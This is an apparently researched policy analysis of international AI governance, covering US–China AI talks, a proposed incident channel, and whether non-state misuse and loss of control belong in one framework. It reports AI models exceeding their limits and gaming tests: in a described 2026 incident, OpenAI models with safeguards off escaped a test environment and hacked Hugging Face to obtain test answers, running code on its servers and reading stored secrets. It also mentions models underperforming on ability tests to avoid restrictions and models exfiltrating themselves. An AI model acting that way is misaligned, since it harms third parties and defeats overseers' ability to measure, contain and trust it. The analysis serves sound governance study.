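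The panel could still be useful on misuse. Governments disagree about how much AI helps a would-be bioterrorist, and a panel with members from every region could give them, including those that distrust American or British testing, a common account of the evidence. But the panel has to rely on published research, and companies and intelligence services hold some of the best evidence on biological risk and have good reasons to keep it private. The panel is also not allowed to tell governments what policy to adopt. The Dialogue gives nearly every government a place to discuss misuse together, but it cannot impose duties on anyone.

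### What Washington and Beijing have published, and what officials have said

The US–China talks involve the two governments that could do the most about frontier AI, since most of the leading developers are in their territory. There are many claims about what the presidents agreed, and some have little supporting evidence. The table separates official accounts from officials' remarks.

| Meeting | Official accounts | Officials' remarks |
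|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries of a first exchange; no joint statement | |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China: the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Bessent: a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Bessent: talks could cover runaway agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors |
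| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's state news agency: Xi's call to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control | Bessent: humans take part in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by China", which Geopolitechs takes as a likely reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including chip controls.

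The two governments sent different kinds of officials. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included AI safety specialists. The Foreign Ministry department that handles relations with North America led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilize the relationship, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks.

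Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, is harsher. He says the Chinese "weren't really interested in negotiating in good faith on shared risks" and cared most about catching up, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). McGuire gives only the American side, and both governments described the meeting as constructive at the time.

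In Lima that November, the White House announced that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with that result, which suggests that talks with no immediate outcome can still lead to one later. But the Lima statement covers how the two governments handle their own nuclear weapons, not what non-state groups do. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

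### Beijing, May 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the United States and China would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Anthropic's Mythos model had recently found serious flaws in widely used software, and that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system.

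Bessent's wording leaves open what the protocol would do. Taken literally, to "get ahold of" a model means to obtain the model itself, by stealing or downloading it. Lawder summarised the protocol as keeping non-state actors from "exploiting" the most powerful models, which would cover a criminal who pays for an ordinary account. AI Safety in China quotes a similar remark by Bessent about halting the "proliferation" of powerful models to non-state actors.

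If Bessent meant keeping non-state actors from obtaining the models, the protocol would restrict China more than the United States. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, whereas the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. The protocol could therefore end up requiring Chinese companies to stop publishing powerful models. Bessent may not have intended this, but a Chinese negotiator would surely notice it.

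He also made the offer sound one-sided, telling CNBC that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". The same week, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that China would not accept being brought into compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as a pretext for restricting open-source models.

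Trump was less definite than his Treasury Secretary. On the flight home he told reporters he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked which ones, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to Tech Times. He told Fox News it was "a little hard" to set guardrails while the two countries were competing.

China then confirmed that there would be talks, but not what they would cover. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's official report, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he speaks of AI's development, its governance and the common welfare, but not of non-state actors. On the US side, Bessent had named a subject, but Geopolitechs noted after Guo's briefing that the White House had yet to announce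 a dialogue formally. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, presents the results of the visit as deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

China announced only an agreement to talk, and Tech Times judged that Trump's remarks fell well short of a formal agreement. Any report that the two presidents signed an AI safety pact in Beijing therefore needs a published text to support it.

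Some signs suggest that Beijing shares the concern Bessent described. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries worry about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Just before the visit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that AI was giving non-state actors the ability to carry out biological and cyber attacks. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and recommended focusing on narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap. Her colleague Sun Chenghao included terrorist misuse among the risks the two countries should assess together. Academics like these influence the debate in Beijing, but they don't speak for the government.

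### Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the Beijing visit, but they took about four months to begin. On 21 July, Reuters reported that the two sides planned an AI dialogue before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Asia Times (2026). Asia Times expected the main topics to be the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property.

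The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI besides the headline and lists no topics. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

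Four days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump seemed to play this down. He posted that AI would be a big subject but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said China felt the same and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). At the White House a few hours later, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Their governments agreed to more than Trump's post suggested. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry issued its own statement the next day. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for communicating about AI incidents and another meeting in or before November. Berkowitz reports that the White House claimed the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement used "AI".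 It was one page long and light on detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Judging by the accounts from Berkowitz, ABC News and EconoTimes, neither government's text mentions non-state actors. The subject comes from Bessent's remark about what future talks could cover, which Yeni Şafak reported separately from the agreement. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include it, and neither government has ruled it out, but nothing China has published commits it to discussing the subject.

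EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports the same pattern in other parts of the agenda. Bessent said he expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's summary listed neither. Most of what the public knows about the agenda therefore comes from one American official's account of what he hopes to discuss.

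### What the incident channel could carry

The channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, and it could help with misuse even if no text provides for that. If an American company discovered a criminal gang using its model to attack Chinese hospitals, the company would probably know before the Chinese police did, and Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing.

Experts who have discussed the channel have mostly described other incidents. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. In both examples, an AI system has gone wrong, and a government that warned the other would be admitting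 a fault at one of its own companies.

A warning about a terrorist might be easier to send, because neither government is to blame. But a developer who sees a user asking for help with a dangerous pathogen might be unable to tell a terrorist from a student. If the developer's government passed on every such case, the other government would soon stop paying attention, and if it waited until it was certain, the warning might come too late. With an open-weight model, there may be no developer monitoring use who could give a warning.

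According to EconoTimes, the two governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. LaRoche argued that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government could also mistake a criminal attack using the other country's model for an attack by that country's government.

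The channel also has only two members. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A US–China channel would not have included Australia, and it would not include most countries that a criminal group might attack.

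### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent counted their unwritten agreement on a human role in military decisions among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement resembles the Lima statement but covers other military action as well as nuclear weapons. Because it concerns what armies do, it doesn't address misuse by non-state actors.

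The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control. Xi may have been referring to terrorist misuse, American cyber weapons, or both.

The claim that the two leaders agreed on guardrails in Shenzhen rests on what Trump told journalists. According to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026), he said at a press conference that they had agreed to put in place some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He did not say what the guardrails were, and the White House had not answered the Epoch Times's request for more information by publication. His remarks are weak evidence that any rules exist, though they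 suggest he had become more willing to talk about rules than he was in September.

Bessent also said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The first claim is wrong as it stands, because agents built on OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. If he meant attacks by criminals, he may have a point about models that anyone can download, but he offered no figures. His claim will not help the talks, because if Washington believes that misuse is a Chinese problem, it will treat an agreement on non-state actors as a list of things for China to do.

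It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. Experts cited by VOA expected the round around or during the Shenzhen summit, but reports from the summit describe a conversation between the presidents. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report of 20 November, mentions Bessent's earlier meetings with He Lifeng to create the dialogue but no new session. Officials may have met without telling the press, as they sometimes do, or postponed the round.

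McGuire told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the US–China relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for now, short of an agreement, is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

### The declaration with Russia, and the G20

After their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a four-point joint declaration. They promised to promote UN reform and increase supplies of refined fuel, and they defended the immunity of state officials before international courts. They also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Ozimek (2026), *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, and *Ce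 prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*, a summary of the Chinese version by the Moldovan broadcaster PRO TV Chișinău, list the same four points.

The declaration's four points do not include AI or biological weapons. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on artificial intelligence, trade and regional conflicts, but it may be describing the conversation rather than the declaration, since the other accounts of the text contain no such pledge. Ozimek adds that all three governments published similar versions, so a fifth point would be easy to spot.

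The omission of biological weapons is a little surprising, because the three leaders promised a dialogue on the spread of nuclear weapons and all three countries belong to the BWC. They could easily have added biological weapons, particularly as Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Perhaps nobody suggested it. The United States has also accused Russia of keeping an illegal biological weapons programme, which would make the subject uncomfortable at a friendly meeting.

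Trump and Xi expect to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami in mid-December. Reuters's report from Shenzhen, carried by AsiaOne, links that meeting to unresolved tariff issues and mentions no plan to discuss AI. Bessent may raise non-state actors there again, but the leaders will also need time to discuss extending the trade truce. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Miliband told the Security Council that it would put AI at the centre of its presidency. Britain, which put misuse on the agenda at Bletchley, could then raise it with a group that includes the United States, China, India and Russia.

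## The case for one framework covering misuse and loss of control together

If Britain raises misuse at the G20, it will have to decide whether to raise loss of control too, as it did at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known supporter of treating the two together, listed both dangers when he briefed the Security Council. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and helped lead the drafting of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Those two documents contain most of the material for a single framework, but neither quite argues for one, because the report recommends no policies and the code is for companies that offer models in Europe.

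### How the two documents arrange the risks

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, along with scams and manipulation. Malfunctions include loss of control and ordinary unreliability. Systemic risks are the effects that widespread use of AI may have on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The first edition, from January 2025, used the same groups but covered more risks, including bias, market concentration, privacy and copyright, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that edition. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, but kept biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control.

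The same classification could also support two separate agreements, since it puts misuse and loss of control in different groups. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives better support for a single agreement by separating risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", which are conditions that contribute to several risks at once. Competition is one such condition. Bengio and colleagues warn that it can push companies to spend less on safeguards, and a company that does so will probably be worse at stopping both terrorists and runaway agents. An agreement that covered only terrorists would do little about this competition.

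The EU's drafters went further and wrote rules. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, offer developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part, contains four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
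- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers.

For the weapons and cyber risks, the drafters ask whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for "malicious actors" or makes an attack much worse, regardless of whether the attacker works for a government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a single process in which developers identify, analyse and reduce risks, repeating these steps until every risk is acceptable. The experts who chaired the drafting think their text could be a starting point for global standards. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, a manageable number for an international framework too.

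### The argument in steps

The case for a single framework goes roughly as follows.

1. The models that could help a terrorist or a criminal are the same models that might escape their developers' control.
2. Many of the abilities that make a model dangerous are the same in both cases.
3. Developers and governments can therefore use the same tests, security measures and incident reports for both.
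4. If governments handle the two dangers separately, some incidents will fall between them.
5. So one framework should cover both.

Few people would dispute the first step of the argument, but by itself it does little to show that one framework should cover both risks. A car can be dangerous because its driver is drunk or because its brakes are bad, and we license drivers and inspect brakes separately.

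The second step is much more convincing for hacking than for biology. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control requires a model with sufficient abilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful intention, but the model still needs the abilities. A system that resisted its operators might have to break into other computers or stop people from shutting it down, and a criminal gang would pay for much the same skills. The abilities that Bengio and colleagues list as relevant to loss of control include planning, deception, persuasion and self-replication, but no biological ones. A model wouldn't need to know anything about pathogens to escape, and knowing a great deal about them wouldn't necessarily make it disobedient. Weapons-related abilities and the ability to evade oversight are different, even though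 the EU's drafters put both on one list of fourteen.

Testing links the two dangers more closely, even in biology. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If a model did this on a biology test, the testers would underestimate how much it could help a terrorist. Anyone who tests for biological misuse therefore has to ask whether the model is hiding its abilities, which is a question about control. Under the text copied by the Future of Life Institute, developers must design their tests to minimise deception by the model and must also match the skill of the people who might misuse it. Biological testing depends on checks for deception more than the reverse, because a tester can look for deception without knowing any biology. Each testing team is also expected to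 have expertise in the particular risk, so a shared testing system would still need different specialists.

Security against theft serves both purposes as well. The EU's drafters use one term, "(self-)exfiltration", for the removal of a model's parameters from secure storage by an outsider, by the model itself, or by both. Companies must plan for a non-state group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Defenses against such a group won't necessarily stop a model from removing its own parameters, since the model starts inside those defenses.

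Incident reporting is the easiest part of a framework to share between misuse and loss of control. Signatories must report serious incidents at any stage in a model's life, including before release. According to the law firm BCLP, they have two days to report that a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline depends on the harm, so a company can report before it knows whether anyone intended it. The drafters also say that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar rule might make an international system easier to accept.

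The fourth step, about gaps, partly concerns people who want AI systems to escape. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think humans should have less control. They also suggest that some people may become so attached to AI systems that they try to free them. Nobody knows how common such motives are. But a person who deliberately released an unstoppable system would be both misusing AI and causing a loss of control, and if separate agreements covered these two risks, the parties to each might leave the case to the other.

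### The Hugging Face break-in from the victim's side

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and had concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack, but they did not know which model powered the agents. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken and an open-weight model without any. Either would normally mean that a person was misusing AI, and the company reported the attack to law enforcement.

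On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards to test their full hacking ability. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. "No human directed the attack," according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

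That is true of the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff had told the models to solve hacking problems and had removed the filters that would normally have stopped them. By the looser definition this was a loss of control, because the models did what their operators didn't intend and got past the barriers meant to contain them. By the stricter definition of Bengio and colleagues it probably wasn't, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. People can therefore reasonably disagree about how to classify the attack, even though most of the facts are known.

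In the week of the attack, Hugging Face had no good way to tell whether a criminal had given the agents their goal. Its logs showed what the agents did on its servers, and they might have looked much the same either way. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for people who defend networks, treats the difference as almost irrelevant to them. It argues that the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", are new, but the defences are largely familiar. The distinction matters more to governments, which would pursue a criminal but would ask a developer to improve its containment.

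Suppose that Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, and that Washington and Beijing had a channel only for reporting misuse by non-state actors. Beijing could have sent a warning on 16 July, since misuse was the best guess. On 21 July Washington would have learned from OpenAI that no criminal was involved, and the incident would have fallen outside the channel's scope just as the most useful information arrived. A channel only for loss of control would have failed earlier, because Beijing would have had little reason to use it until OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Such a delay could matter to other victims, since OpenAI later found that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident.

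This was also a fairly easy case, because OpenAI noticed the activity itself, admitted responsibility and worked with the victim. Even so, outsiders learned the details slowly. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) was still listing what remained unknown in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's technical report showed only in late August that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports those figures and adds that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

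Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that governments could make companies share full records of what their agents do, according to Xinhua. Such records would often show whether a person had set an agent's goal. They could also contain usable attack techniques, so governments would have to restrict who could read them.

The incident is strong evidence for a channel triggered by effects. Paul Triolo's suggested trigger for the US–China channel, unauthorised access by an agent, would have covered the attack from the first day, whoever was behind it. The incident is weaker evidence for combining misuse and loss of control in the rest of a framework, because two governments could report all serious AI incidents through one channel and still negotiate separately about terrorists and containment.

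### Whether the remedies are too different

Critics of a joint framework can accept all of this and reply that a shared diagnosis is no use if the remedies differ. The usual remedy for misuse is to limit access, for example by checking who the users are and refusing dangerous requests. The remedy for loss of control is to make models reliable and contain them when they aren't. A perfectly reliable model would still be very useful to a terrorist who got access to it. Checking every customer's identity would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents weren't acting for a customer.

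The remedies OpenAI named after the attack show more overlap between the two problems than this suggests. OpenAI said it needed to strengthen its models' alignment (roughly, how well their behaviour matches what people intend), the cyber protections it uses during tests, and its monitoring of internal testing. Alignment is a remedy for loss of control. The cyber protections exist mainly to stop misuse, but a filter that blocks hacking can work whether a criminal or the model chose the target. Monitoring helps with both. However, the filters were off because OpenAI was testing for misuse, and that test led to the loss of control. Two bodies with separate rules could easily have made this worse if one had demanded realistic tests of hacking ability while the other was responsible for containment but not involved in the tests.

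Biological misuse fits a joint framework less well than cyber misuse does, because controls on laboratory suppliers have no equivalent for loss of control. The EU's drafters dealt with this by requiring the same procedure for all four risks, while letting developers set separate danger levels for each and choose suitable safeguards. That works in the EU partly because one regulator, the AI Office, receives all the reports. In most governments, bioterrorism is the responsibility of health and security officials who have never tested a language model, and a joint framework would have to involve them.

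### Whether misuse would crowd out loss of control

Some who worry most about loss of control fear a joint framework for another reason. Officials with limited time will probably begin with the danger they understand, which is misuse. A terrorist with a virus is easy to picture, and governments have police forces and laws for such people. Loss of control is harder to imagine, and the evidence for it is thinner. Bengio and colleagues write that risks such as cybersecurity vulnerabilities now have robust evidence, while evidence for risks from future abilities relies on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the World Internet Conference's study, also finds that evidence and severity differ across the main risks.

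The summit texts offer little support for the fear that misuse will crowd out loss of control, since governments named and later dropped the two dangers together. The crowding out seems to happen afterwards, when companies and government institutes do the work. The company policies that METR compared cover misuse far more consistently than loss of control, and the British and American institutes have turned towards security.

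The EU's code, for example, exempts a model from its security rules if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This is sensible if the worry is theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. It makes less sense if the worry is that the weaker model might copy itself out of the developer's systems, although the developer's other duties still apply.

Supporters of one framework can answer that separate frameworks would do more to hold back work on loss of control. Governments that had agreed on terrorist misuse might never negotiate a second agreement on loss of control, whereas a developer who signs the EU's code must assess that risk even if it thinks it remote. The fear that a joint framework would hold back this work may also be a little out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for loss of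 control, as they strictly define it, and could not operate autonomously for long enough. Five months later, agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. That incident falls well short of the scenarios they describe, but it has given officials a concrete example.

### Whether a long list produces vague text

Diplomats often get agreement on a long list by weakening each item, as in the Bletchley Declaration's vague sentence on cybersecurity and biotechnology. Lists also tend to grow. Once a list contains two dangers, somebody will ask why it leaves out discrimination or lost jobs, and the first edition of Bengio's Report shows how long the list can get.

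The EU's drafters had the same trouble and "seesawed" on which risks to include, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Early drafts included the infringement of fundamental rights. The drafters eventually settled on a short list of risks with strict duties. Developers must still consider a much longer list, which includes privacy, the environment and democratic processes, but they have more freedom in how they assess those risks. The AI Act also gave the drafters a rule for excluding risks, because a systemic risk has to be specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An international framework could adopt both the two lists and the exclusion rule.

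The result is far more precise than any summit declaration, which shows that a text can cover several risks without being vague. But the drafters were independent experts who had nine months, a law already in force and a regulator waiting for the text. Governments at a summit have none of these, and any one of them can refuse to sign. Whether they would do better with a shorter list of risks depends on how narrow agreements have fared elsewhere.

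## The case for a narrow agreement on non-state misuse first

Terrorists and criminals could use AI against both the United States and China, and neither government would gain from it. Some experts therefore want the two to agree about misuse by non-state actors first, and to leave loss of control, military AI and the speed of AI development for later. This proposal assumes that rivals can agree more easily on a short agenda than a long one, and more easily on non-state misuse than on another single topic.

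### Why rivals might agree

A common enemy gives the US and China a reason to act even if they distrust each other. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, terrorist organisations could use more capable AI to threaten both countries and the rest of the world. Each country also depends on the other's defences. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the argument that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of the COVID pandemic. American factories could run out of parts even if no American computer was attacked.

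A narrow agreement would also require governments to give up very little. Nearly all of them have already renounced biological weapons, so by promising to stop AI from helping terrorists make one, they would lose nothing they openly seek. Limiting the speed of AI development would require them to give up much more, because the United States and China each hope to be ahead. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless urged the two governments to discuss pace in their September talks.

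This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, since many governments run hacking units. A government gives up little by promising to keep knowledge of software flaws from criminals, but it could lose a lot by sharing that knowledge with a rival to help it repair its systems. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) includes separate forecasts for the September summit by fellows of CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Elly Rostoum wrote in hers that neither side had much appetite for working together on cybersecurity.

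Some experts regard non-state misuse as a promising subject. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* compares possible topics for talks by feasibility and value. Weapons risks from AI models, biosecurity controls and non-state actors ranked near the top, along with nuclear risk. But participants in unofficial US–China dialogues were more optimistic than others about nearly every topic, so the ratings may partly reflect who gave them.

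### What the two governments could agree to

The best-known proposal is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic put to the Security Council. He had already said he hoped Trump and Xi could agree on it in September, according to a news report quoted in *Silly* (2026), a post hostile to the idea on the personal blog A Plebe's Site. In the same report, he said limiting the speed of AI progress was a longer-term aim and "very difficult" because of the military incentives. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reported that in June he had joined Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in calling for laws to stop people using AI to make biological weapons.

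To add anything new, the ban would have to commit each government to requiring safeguards from its developers, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and blocking dangerous requests. Governments have already promised not to develop biological weapons by any means, and terrorists won't sign an agreement.

A Plebe's Site objects that the United States could not detect a violation before China used the resulting weapon, because AI work happens on closed networks. This is a serious objection to relying on the ban to restrain a state's secret laboratory, but less so for safeguards on public models, which outsiders can test. For example, MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models.

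The most detailed proposals for preventing non-state misuse come from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. The essays in this collection are by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings has run since 2019 with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Chan wants the two countries to agree on safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on the information models provide about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise he expects "safety arbitrage", in which a terrorist who can't get help from one country's models tries the other's. If the Kimi result is typical, Chinese developers would at first have to do more to meet a shared minimum, so this may be the hardest of his proposals to negotiate.

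He also wants the governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of their requests, their patterns of behaviour and possibly their identities. This could stop a gang from opening accounts with a Chinese company after an American one has banned it. But the two governments may disagree about who is a terrorist. Kevin Allison, another of the CEPA fellows, thinks Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Communist Party. If Beijing asked an American official for a suspect's chat logs, the official would have to consider whether the suspect was a dissident.

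Chan's third proposal is an emergency channel, partly for attacks disguised to look as if they came from the other country. This proposal is the closest to happening, since the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a more modest proposal, in which technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to exchange best practices for testing models and reducing risks. Neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's, so there would be nothing to negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out chip export controls and Chinese access to American models, and would not press China to restrict its open-source models. Their short list of risks goes beyond misuse to include faulty code and mistaken advice that could damage critical infrastructure.

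Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports Chan's ideas but doubts they will be enough. He thinks they will work only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of using advanced technologies against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence, which goes far beyond a narrow agenda.

### What Chinese experts have proposed

Chinese experts were interested in non-state misuse before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned it in May 2026. Two months earlier, CISS had published *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026). In the Chinese edition, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn that terrorist groups and international criminal gangs could use frontier AI to threaten peace and security. One of the report's six essays, by Xiao Qian, is partly about disagreements over how to understand the risk.

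Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, wrote that preventing such harm is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals". He set three conditions for cooperation. The two countries should focus on specific high-risk uses and leave political values aside. They should start with small steps, such as each adopting basic limits on its models' output about chemical and biological weapons, and build trust through practice. The measures must not hold back poorer countries' development, so he prefers technical safeguards and stronger institutions to broad limits on who can have the technology.

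Qi's last condition could conflict with the American position if Bessent's remark in May was about limiting who can download powerful models. Qi would instead limit particular uses, which is hard to do with open-weight models.

Several Chinese experts want the two sides to agree on vocabulary early. Xiao's suggestions in May, as AI Safety in China summarised them, included a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, along with technical exchanges on testing and joint or parallel exercises. Work on vocabulary has begun. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes a February 2025 session with Brookings at which the two sides proposed 20 terms and each gave its own definition of the same nine, which let them see where they differed.

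Shared terms are easier to agree on than red lines, which are limits that neither side may cross. To set a red line for biological misuse, governments would have to decide how much help from a model is too much, and the companies that have tried this use different baselines. The limit might also be out of date within a year as models improve. Red lines are easier to draw where the forbidden act is clear. Sun Chenghao of CISS wants mutually acceptable red lines for AI in the command of nuclear weapons, because he considers a complete ban on such use unrealistic.

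These writers want cooperation on specific problems, but they rarely propose non-state misuse as the only subject. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would limit talks to high-risk issues, but her list includes cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and nuclear command. An article from CISS suggests organising the dialogue around the three groups of risks in the *International AI Safety Report*. It calls the first group misuse by non-state actors, while the report calls it "malicious use", which could include misuse by governments. The narrower name makes the subject easier for two governments to discuss.

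### Lewis's objection

James Lewis, a CEPA fellow, thinks hopes for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are unrealistic (*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026). He was writing in August, after news that American researchers had used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria led to more calls for such an agreement. He sets three conditions.

1. The parties must see the same threat. The Cuban Missile Crisis and memories of the Second World War gave American and Soviet leaders a common fear, which led to a generation of arms agreements.
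2. They must all agree that they need to do something about it. Lewis thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the US, and that China believes it can manage them without pausing development. Neither export controls nor technical safeguards can replace that political consent.
3. They must accept limits on who takes part. Every additional participant makes agreement harder, so he rejects the United Nations as a place to start. He would also refuse company leaders an equal seat, because their presence could turn a negotiation into a seminar.

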